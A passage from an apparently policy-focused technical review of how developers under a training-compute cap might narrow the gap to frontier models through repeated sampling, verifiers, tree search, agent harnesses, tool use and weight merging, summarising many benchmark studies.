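Coverage, c, often followed a smooth curve, c ≈ exp(akᵇ), as the number of attempts, k, grew over several orders of magnitude. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), later work traced this shape to the spread of difficulty within a test, since there are always some problems that a model solves very rarely. Brown and colleagues also found that curves for models in the same family have nearly the same shape but are shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. The weaker model therefore needs a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage, and it stays behind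 by about the same factor if both developers multiply their attempts by a hundred.

Small models can compensate partly because each attempt uses less compute. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-70B on four tests at equal inference compute. The smaller model had higher coverage on three, but the larger model was almost always better on the programming contests. The title of *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) indicates that a developer who plans to sample heavily may do best with a small model trained on many tokens, which weakens the case for a larger model trained on fewer.

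It is also unclear how well results from 2024 carry over to reasoning models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* warns that reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its coverage over 256 attempts.

### Choosing among the answers

A developer who has generated a hundred answers has to pick one. Majority voting returns the most common final answer. Best-of-n sampling returns the answer that a verifier scores highest, as in the school mathematics experiment by Cobbe and colleagues. A trained verifier is also called a reward model.

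Majority voting improves on a single answer only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If 30 percent of a model's answers are right and 40 percent share the same mistake, a vote among a thousand answers will almost always be wrong. If the wrong answers are scattered instead, with none above 10 percent, the vote will almost always be right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this to explain why coverage keeps rising while the accuracy of voting levels off, because coverage counts a problem as solved if any answer is right, even if that answer is too rare to win the vote.

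Sampling more answers can raise coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, much more than it raises the accuracy of the selected answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of 100. Coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but accuracy with the best of their selection methods, which included voting and a reward model, rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern with open-weight models and a verifier trained for the purpose. On its harder problems, going from 8 to 16 answers raised coverage from 60.3 to 68.9 percent, but the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at about 38 percent.

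### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Many verifiers do accept or reject each answer, so a program can keep sampling until one passes. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If f is 5 percent, the verifier accepts 5 percent of wrong answers. A model with p at 1 percent produces 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones in 10,000 attempts. The verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17 percent of the accepted answers are right. With p at 40 percent, 93 percent of them are right.

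The formula does not include the number of attempts, so more sampling makes it more likely that some answer will pass but does not make an accepted answer more likely to be right. In this example, the weak model's accepted answers are less reliable than a single unchecked answer from the strong model, which is right 40 percent of the time. For 93 percent of its accepted answers to be right, the weak model would need a verifier that accepts only about 0.08 percent of wrong answers, a rate 66 times lower than before.

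In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used models of different strength to generate at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. They used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether accepted programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of these models, even unlimited sampling could not match one attempt by GPT-4o.

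Accepted answers also become less reliable as a model makes more attempts at a set of tasks of mixed difficulty. It solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and most of the accepted answers to the remaining hard tasks are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of accepting a wrong program at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one. With that weighting, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if compute was free. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found a similar effect in mathematics. When human experts checked the accepted answers, they more often found errors in those that had taken more attempts to produce.

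These limits depend on the verifier, which a developer can improve without using a larger model. Much of the effect that Stroebl and colleagues measured came from tasks with poor tests. Checking a solution may also be easier for a model than producing one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) combined several prompts, each aimed at a typical error, and got the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B to match Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at judging proofs. For attempts to break into a private copy of a program, the false-positive rate f is close to zero, so the false-positive limit offers little protection against hacking.

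### Search guided by a verifier

Best-of-n sampling wastes computation on answers that went wrong early. Tree search tries to avoid this by checking partial answers. It needs a process reward model, which estimates from an unfinished solution how likely the model is to reach the right answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained one by letting a language model finish solutions many times from each step and recording how often it succeeded. Their main search method, beam search, worked as follows with, for example, a budget of 16 and a width of 4:

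1. The language model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The process reward model scores them.
3. The program keeps the best four and discards the rest.
4. The language model continues each of the four in four different ways, which makes 16 again.
5. The program repeats the scoring and selection until the solutions are complete, then adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

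They also tried lookahead search, which writes a few further steps before scoring each partial solution and therefore costs more.

The tests used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems, with up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search did clearly better than best-of-n with small budgets, but often did worse with large ones. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute. More thorough search found more false positives, which are wrong solutions that the process reward model rated highly. Some were padded with repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

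Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them without help. Beam search improved results on moderately hard problems but worsened them on easy ones when the compute budget was large. No method made meaningful progress on the hardest fifth. When they chose the method according to difficulty, they could match best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute.

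They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered once. Both had the same total compute for training and use, so the small model's compute per question depended on the expected workload. If the models generate 0.16 tokens in use for every training token, their formula gives the small model about 260 times its normal inference compute. At 22 tokens per training token, it gives only 16 times. The small model generally did better on easy and intermediate problems, or where the workload was light, while the larger model did better on the hardest problems and under heavy workloads.

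An excluded developer cannot make this trade because the law limits its training compute. It can use more inference compute than the experiment's equal-compute rule allows, but nothing in the experiment suggests that this would help with the hardest problems. The comparison is also uneven because the larger model had no extra inference compute.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports far bigger reversals with open models. With a search strategy fitted to the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH and AIME 2024. These results come from only two tests, both of competition mathematics with short, definite answers. A theoretical paper, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), explains that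 going further is difficult partly because a verifier that can judge finished answers cannot necessarily identify which unfinished one to pursue.

### Open models in programming contests

The strongest demonstration of sampling with an open model comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b. The contest has six problems, divided into 39 subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem.

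The model wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input is valid. The system ran every candidate on the test inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then entered one program from each group in ten matches against programs from other groups. In each match, gpt-oss-120b read both programs and chose the better one. Finally, the system submitted programs from the groups with the most wins.

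The score rose from 332 out of 600 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000, ten points above the best silver medallist. Selection was essential, since choosing submissions at random from the same 5,000 programs scored 300 and a form of majority voting scored 314. OpenAI's own unreleased system scored 533 in the same contest, but the company has not disclosed the methods or compute it used.

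Generating the programs took 7.3 billion tokens, and the matches took another 7.3 billion. At two operations per active parameter per token, winning a contest medal therefore took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is roughly one thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b, but far more than an ordinary request uses.

This model was almost certainly trained above the MIRI cap. Samadi and colleagues also generated 5,000 programs per subtask with gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. None of them reached gold, even with unlimited submissions, which are equivalent to perfect selection. Both gpt-oss models gained more from extra samples than the other two, so training affects how much a model benefits from sampling as well as its initial performance. An excluded developer could have won the medal with downloaded weights, but probably not with a model it was allowed to train.

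A broader test is less favourable to sampling. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares five inexpensive models, given up to four times the token allowance of one answer, with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger closed model. On 100 programming problems, gpt-oss-120b improved from 91 to 97 percent when it wrote two programs and submitted the one that passed more of the example tests. Opus scored 93 percent, or 99 percent after the researchers supplied a missing software library. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the inexpensive models, scored 99 percent with one attempt.

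Choosing well among programs again mattered more than generating more of them. When the models wrote three programs each, at least one was correct in 457 of 500 cases. Choosing by the example tests would have selected a correct one in 453 of them. When the models judged their own programs, they submitted a correct one in only 376, often because the judging step returned no choice.

In mathematics, where there were no example tests, the best result from sampling came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which rose from 46 to 52 problems out of 60. Opus solved 57 in one attempt and cost less, at 10 cents per problem against 18. gpt-oss-120b rose from 32 to 35. Yang and colleagues used a budget of only four answers, compared with 5,000 programs per subtask at the IOI, so their results do not show how far these models could improve with more sampling. With four answers, every one of them still trailed a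 stronger model in mathematics, and buying the stronger model's answer could be cheaper.

The same study included tasks in which a model operates apps. An attempt at these tasks can make permanent changes, so the models could compare several plans but carry out only one. This lowered the average score, partly because some models failed to produce plans in the required format. Opus completed 92.5 percent of these tasks, and the best inexpensive model completed 51 percent.

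### Open models in mathematical proof

A proof checker is close to the ideal verifier. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so f is effectively zero and a proof found by luck is as valid as any other. The checker also reports where a failed proof goes wrong, so the model can repair it instead of starting again.

*VERITAS* (2026) used these reports to guide search with two inexpensive general-purpose models, without training. They solved 86.9 and 82.8 percent of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test of formal proofs. Over 40 percent of the proofs the search found continued from steps that Lean had confirmed in a rejected attempt. The weaker model gained more, which narrowed the gap, though the stronger one may have had less room to improve.

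Proofs in ordinary language have no such checker, so developers have trained models to check them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, for its open DeepSeekMath-V2, trained a proof writer, a verifier and a second verifier to check the first, then used a lot of compute on verification at inference. An excluded developer could copy the search, but it would need either DeepSeek's weights or enough permitted training to build its own verifiers.

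*h1* (2026) tested open and closed general-purpose models on formal proof using the same method. Each model wrote a proof, read Lean's response and tried again, with no prescribed search procedure. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 problems in FATE-X, a set of advanced algebra problems, with at most $14.35 of inference per problem. Leanstral 1.5, a model specialised in formal proofs, was reported to solve 34. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 in the same loop as DeepSeek, at $38 per problem.

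## Experiments on tools and agent harnesses

Some of the proof-writing systems described above ran inside a small harness, which passed Lean's error reports back to the model. A harness for programming or office work runs the same kind of loop with more tools, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Some good harnesses are free to download, so an excluded developer can use much the same software as anyone else. This brings the developer closer to the frontier only if weak models gain more from a harness than strong ones do, and experiments have given conflicting results on this.

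### The parts of a harness

A language model produces only text, so to act, it writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to run a command or open a file. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six functions: presenting observations, managing context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and progress, and checking results.

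Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, studied five parts of a harness that they could switch on and off separately:

- The tool interface is the set of actions the model can request. At its simplest it is a command line. A richer one adds separate tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files.
- Context handling determines what the model can still see late in a long run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and every command adds more. The harness can move long outputs into files, drop old messages or replace them with a summary.
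- A planning tool keeps a short to-do list, which the model updates and the harness puts back into the prompt.
- Subagents are separate runs of a model that start with an empty history and a narrower job, such as testing, and then report to the main run.
- Stored skills are written instructions for recurring jobs, such as finding out why a program won't compile. The prompt lists only short descriptions, and the model loads the full text when it needs it.

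### One task, step by step

ProgramBench, one of the three benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used, asks a model to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The model can run the original but has to write its own version. One of the 200 tasks is jq, a command-line tool for extracting and transforming data. In a harness with all five parts, a run might go as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the task, the available tools and the list of skills.
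2. The model asks to run the original program on a small input, and the harness returns the output. Each such trial is a probe.
3. After enough probes, the model writes the source files and asks the harness to compile them.
4. The compiler reports an error, and the model edits the file and tries again.
5. A subagent runs both programs on the same inputs and reports any differences.
6. The model goes on correcting and comparing until it submits the program or reaches the limit of 300 steps.

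The benchmark then tests the submission, using 6,491 tests for jq. In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line, the model used 133 probes and its program passed 25 percent of the tests. Hu and colleagues then added the five parts to mini-SWE-agent to make NanoHarness, in which the model needed only 43 probes and passed 68 percent. With calcurse, a calendar program, the model made the opposite mistake in the minimal harness, probing the original just three times before writing its own version, which passed 62 percent of the tests. In NanoHarness it made 45 probes and passed 75 percent. The researchers chose these two cases to illustrate the mechanism, and the average gain was much smaller than the one on jq.

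Agents read far more tokens than they write because the model receives the accumulated history again at every step. In the minimal harness, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max read an average of 4 million tokens per ProgramBench task and wrote about 47,000.

### Ten models in two harnesses

For their main comparison, Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full-scale open-source harness. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and 70 from ProgramBench. They also used all 54 tasks from GitTaskBench, in which a model uses existing code to complete practical jobs. The models ran with their reasoning mode off.

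On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode, the richer harness, helped less as the Qwen models improved. Its lead over mini-SWE-agent was 6.00 points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest of the five, and 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. The trend was less smooth for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, only a little and the intermediate models more. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3 percent in OpenCode and 33.7 percent in mini-SWE-agent.

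A lead of 6.00 points is only 18 of 300 tasks, a lead of 2.67 is eight, and the two DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores are two tasks apart, so chance could explain much of the change. But published results on the older SWE-bench Verified show a similar change, where the OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by only 5.47 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

Results on the other two benchmarks were nearly the reverse. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit from OpenCode began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models.

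Hu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the type of task. A software repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually touches a few files, so a harness can help a weak model by supplying the routine, which a strong model doesn't need. Developers may also have trained recent models on this popular kind of task. Rebuilding a whole program can take tens of thousands of lines of code, and the model has to work out how to organise the job. A complex harness gives it more ways to do that but also makes more kinds of mistakes possible.

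This is bad news for an excluded developer who wants to use a harness to catch up on large, open-ended projects. DeepSeek-V3, one of the weaker models in the comparison, took about three times as much training compute as the MIRI cap allows, and it did not reliably gain from OpenCode on ProgramBench. Better training methods could still produce a more capable model below the cap, but the complex harness would help only if the model were good enough to use it.

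### Which parts helped and which hurt

Hu and colleagues tested the five parts on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the strongest model from each family. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14. The table shows the change in points when the researchers added one part or all five. They tried two sets of subagents.

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
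|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents designed for this task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Planning | small gain | small gain |
| Stored skills | gain | larger gain |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| General software subagents | loss | loss |
| All parts together (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Compressing the context cut input tokens by 54 percent for Qwen3.7-Max and by 77 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it probably also removed requirements and test results that the models needed later. The general subagents split the work into the usual stages of software development, such as analysing requirements and designing the architecture, which added coordination without producing what the task needed. The successful subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared it with the new version and reviewed the submission.

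Those three jobs fit ProgramBench very closely, so part of the gain comes from people who knew how to approach the task and built that knowledge into the harness. An excluded developer can do the same, but may have to repeat this for each kind of work.

As with the inference techniques reviewed by Villalobos and Atkinson, the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains. File tools and task-specific subagents would together have raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 10.48 points if their effects were independent, but all the parts combined raised it by 7.37. NanoHarness still came close to the commercial Claude Code, scoring 50.25 against 52.33 with Qwen3.7-Max and 51.35 against 52.76 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A few well-chosen parts were enough for most of the benefit, and they raised input tokens by only 16 percent for one model and 7 percent for the other.

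### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this idea after preregistering the prediction. GAIA is a set of questions that require general assistants to browse, read files and reason over several steps. Five models answered 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times each, in three harnesses. ReAct, the simplest, alternates between reasoning and action. The second assigns planning, acting and reviewing to separate roles, and the third makes the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

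The prediction held for Anthropic's models at Level 1. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for the small Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for the large Opus 4.7. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on its harness at least as much as Haiku, the weakest. It scored 56 percent in ReAct and 84 percent with the three roles. The Level 2 gap was 17 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

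The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs that hit a fault in Anthropic's API, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. ReAct also used different tools from the other two harnesses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the loop. Starace turned reasoning off for all the models, which may have made an explicit plan more useful than usual. Still, nothing in the Level 2 results suggests that a harness mainly helps weaker models. Haiku got only 23 percent of the Level 1 questions right when it had to plan everything first, about half its score in its best harness.

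In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects on longer work. Their 36 tasks gave an agent 2 to 12 hours to improve a piece of code, an AI model or a program for graphics chips. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in the harness provided by each model's developer. The models finished in the same order every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's best result in three runs changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, while the best results of Opus and Kimi under Claude Code were 0.061 apart.

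The average over three runs changed somewhat more. Compared with Claude Code, Kimi gained 0.055 in its own harness and 0.046 in OpenCode, while GPT-5.5 gained 0.019 and 0.014. Changing the harness therefore made Kimi, the weaker model, more consistent without improving its best work much. A developer who already runs every task several times and can recognise the best result would benefit less from the change, because repeated runs also compensate for inconsistency.

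*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. It cites some very large effects. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, solved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. The software firm Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80 to 100 percent by reducing its tools from 15 to 2. However, different teams built these systems with different budgets, and the collection doesn't show how many harness changes made no difference.

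Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, GLM-5.1. Each model tried 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses. Moving from the barest harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness changed them by 2.5 to 5 points. In six of nine comparisons, changing the harness reversed which of two models scored higher.

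That result depends heavily on the choice of models. The researchers picked three that were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the differences between them were bound to be small and easy to reverse. For this reason, they restrict their thesis to models of comparable strength, and it does not cover an excluded developer with a much weaker model.

The choice of harnesses probably explains most of the remaining disagreement with Li and colleagues. The barest harness Zhang and colleagues tested did not retry failed actions, compress the context or check results, whereas Li and colleagues compared three finished products. Replacing a poor harness with a decent one can matter a great deal, usually much more than switching between decent ones. An excluded developer can get a decent harness by using OpenCode, but frontier developers already have one.

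A frontier model can also help write a harness for a weaker one. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study how LongCat-2.0, a weaker Chinese model, handled three tasks, and then revise its harness over four rounds. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same type. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 from the same harness. There was no clear gain on unrelated types of task. LongCat benefited more because the harness had been fitted to its mistakes, but the developer needed access to a stronger model.

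### Models small enough for a home computer

The largest effects come from very small models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran four open-weight models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card. An excluded developer could easily train models of this size. By the usual formula, a developer could train the 1.9-billion-parameter model on almost 88 trillion tokens before reaching the MIRI cap.

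The 18 tasks required the models to produce files, for example by cleaning data or combining records, and a program scored the files from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores in five harnesses. Wang and Huang designed one of these, Mingbird, for small models.

| Parameters | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
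| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |

The best and worst harnesses were between 0.564 and 0.819 apart at every size. Often the harness determined whether the model did any work. In 127 of 357 usable runs, the model left none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended without a crash or timeout. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did almost as well on software repairs with mini-SWE-agent as with OpenCode, but mini-SWE-agent was close to useless here because most of these models could not keep to its format.

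The smallest model scored 0.664 in Mingbird, slightly higher than a model six times its size in OpenCode. That result is fragile, since repeats of the same test with the smallest model gave 0.503 and 0.431. Wang and Huang also could not establish whether the effect of a harness grows or shrinks with model size, because some harnesses scored near zero with the small models, the best ones were close to full marks with the largest, and the 3.7-billion-parameter model came from a different family.

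*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) attributes the large gains to the harness supplying control that small models lack. A small model may know what a literature review looks like but still report that the review is finished without checking that the file exists. Larger models mostly supply this kind of control themselves. On an earlier set of tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of the other harnesses.

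The evidence about how Mingbird does this is mixed. In the system paper, switching off five of Mingbird's six completion checks reduced the score by 0.152. In the later study, switching off all six had no clear effect at any model size, but removing a single rule against repeating the same action lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411. Wang and Huang designed both the tasks and the winning harness, which is another reason to be cautious about the size of its lead.

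Even so, this is the clearest case in these experiments of software replacing something a developer would otherwise get through training. It is a long way from the frontier, since the missing ability is basic persistence in simple office jobs. A larger model that its developer has trained to use tools, such as gpt-oss-20b, would probably gain much less in this way.

### A Python environment on ARC-AGI-2

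ARC-AGI-2 can directly test whether a tool narrows the gap between an open model and a frontier one. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. With a Python environment, a model can write its rule as a program and test it on the examples before answering.

The pivotools site published scores for gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2, a leading closed model at the time, with and without such an environment.

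| | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.2 | Gap in points | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 6.11% | 59.81% | 53.70 | 9.8 |
| With Python | 26.38% | 73.36% | 46.98 | 2.8 |

Python raised the score of the open model, gpt-oss-120b, by 20.27 points and GPT-5.2's by 13.55. The gap between them shrank by about an eighth, while the ratio of GPT-5.2's score to gpt-oss-120b's fell from almost ten to less than three. The ratio fell so far mainly because gpt-oss-120b started with such a low score. GPT-5.2 gained more relative to the number of puzzles each model had failed, since Python eliminated about a third of its failures and about a fifth of gpt-oss-120b's.

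So the gap narrowed slightly, to 47 points. Even with Python, the open model scored less than half of what GPT-5.2 scored without Python. A model trained within the MIRI cap would probably score even lower.

Other tests confirm that frontier models gain from the same kind of tool. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that an agent working in a Python environment raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20, and that the newer Opus 4.6 reached 85.28 percent. Symbolica published the agent's code, which is only 350 lines long. Whoever writes a harness like this first, including an excluded developer trying to catch up, gains hardly any lasting advantage from it.

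In Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), the two sides remained far apart even with a stronger method. Imbue, an AI company, says its method made cheap models two to three times as good at such puzzles and set a record of 34 percent for open-weight models. The same method scored 95 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of 61 points and again a ratio of 2.8. Gemini had almost no room left to improve, so a harder test might have shown a wider gap.

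### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

The successor test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need. The harness made a very large difference on this test, even though it gave the model no new tools.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces low scores by GPT-5.6 Sol to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue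 from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model generated about a sixth as many tokens.

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, showed the same effect at a much higher level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, designed the Standard harness to treat all developers' models alike. That harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows the scores at four reasoning settings, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

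| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gain is also large when effort is held fixed, at 36 points for maximum effort and 45 for high effort. Longer reasoning helped a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other, apparently because much of the extra inference compute was making up for lost memory. Experiments that vary only the length of a model's reasoning can therefore give very different results in different harnesses.

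### Adding ability and uncovering it

A harness that restores a model's own reasoning adds no new ability. Astra could already play these games, and its results with the Standard harness understated how well. The drop in cost also suggests this, since the model no longer had to repeat work it had already done. A Python environment does add ability, because it performs long calculations exactly and tests a proposed rule against the examples, which a model can do only slowly and unreliably in its own text.

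An excluded developer gains little on the frontier by uncovering ability, because it can recover only what training put into its model. With open weights, it can already read and keep all the model's reasoning, so it doesn't depend on a provider to preserve it. Correcting the harness can even show that the gap is wider than it seemed. An open system that scored 60 percent on ARC-AGI-3 would have looked almost level with Astra in the Standard harness, but Astra could score close to 100 percent in a corrected one.

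Hidden ability that a better harness can reveal is a more serious problem for a regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger. If testers run an open-weight model in a harness that discards its reasoning, they may conclude that it is safe to release. Anyone with the weights could then fix the harness in an afternoon, at no extra cost per task, and the developer could not recall the model.

Both sides can use tools that add ability, so the effect of tools on the gap depends on which model uses them better. Python on ARC-AGI-2 helped the weaker model somewhat more in points, and OpenCode on ProgramBench helped the stronger ones. Very strong models also have the advantage of being able to write their own tools. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra built a separate set of tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat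 and a third to predict the guards' patrols. People could write such programs for a weaker model, but they would first have to work out each new game themselves.

Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the models themselves, rather than leaving them to the harness. An excluded developer can imitate some of these abilities in software, as Mingbird does for very small models, or train its own model to have them. Doing so counts as further training, which MIRI's draft restricts.

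## Experiments on merging the weights of open models

Unlike a harness, merging changes a model's parameters. It does so by arithmetic on several finished models instead of by training, and usually produces one new model of the same size. In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) merged five models of 4 billion parameters each in 37 seconds. The merged model also takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals, whereas longer reasoning and repeated sampling increase the compute needed for every answer.

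### Why averaging can work at all

Averaging the parameters of two models can work, which is surprising because a model's parameters depend on one another. We can picture the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, as the height of a landscape where each position is one setting of the parameters. Training moves a model down into a valley, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, usually moves it only a short way from there. Two models fine-tuned from the same base therefore tend to end up in the same valley, and the loss stays low along the straight line between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. Their average is the midpoint of that line, so its loss is also low.

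Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on the damage. If S is the greatest curvature of the landscape, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most

(S/8) × (distance between the parents)²

The possible damage is four times as large for parents that are twice as far apart.

Separately trained models usually fail this test even if they have the same design. Suppose a small network has one unit that responds to verbs and another that responds to numbers, and a second network has the same units in the opposite order. Both networks compute the same thing, but averaging their weights produces two units that each respond half to verbs and half to numbers. The n units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders without changing what the network computes, and separate training runs end up with unrelated orders.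 Models fine-tuned from one base keep its order, so their units still match.

Researchers can try to match up the units before averaging. But *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a small hybrid of two model families, still calls merging across different bases at scale an open problem. When models differ in size, many parameters have no counterpart. An excluded developer can average gpt-oss-20b only with other versions of gpt-oss-20b, not with gpt-oss-120b or a Qwen model. It also can't merge anything with a closed frontier model, because it doesn't have the weights.

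### Task vectors

The simplest method that uses the shared base is task arithmetic. If W₀ is the list of the base model's parameters and Wᵢ is the list for a fine-tuned version, the difference Wᵢ − W₀ is that version's task vector. It records how fine-tuning changed each parameter. The merged model is

W₀ + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

where λ is a number that sets how strongly to apply the changes.

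In a two-parameter example, the base model is (2, 5). A version fine-tuned for mathematics is (3, 5), so its task vector is (1, 0). A version fine-tuned for Japanese is (2, 7), so its task vector is (0, 2). With λ at 1, the merged model is (3, 7), which keeps both changes in full. With λ at ½, it is (2.5, 6), which keeps half of each change and is the average of the two fine-tuned versions.

Suppose instead that the Japanese version is (1, 5). Its task vector is (−1, 0), the opposite of the mathematics vector, so the two sum to zero. For any λ, the merged model is the same as the base and loses both skills.

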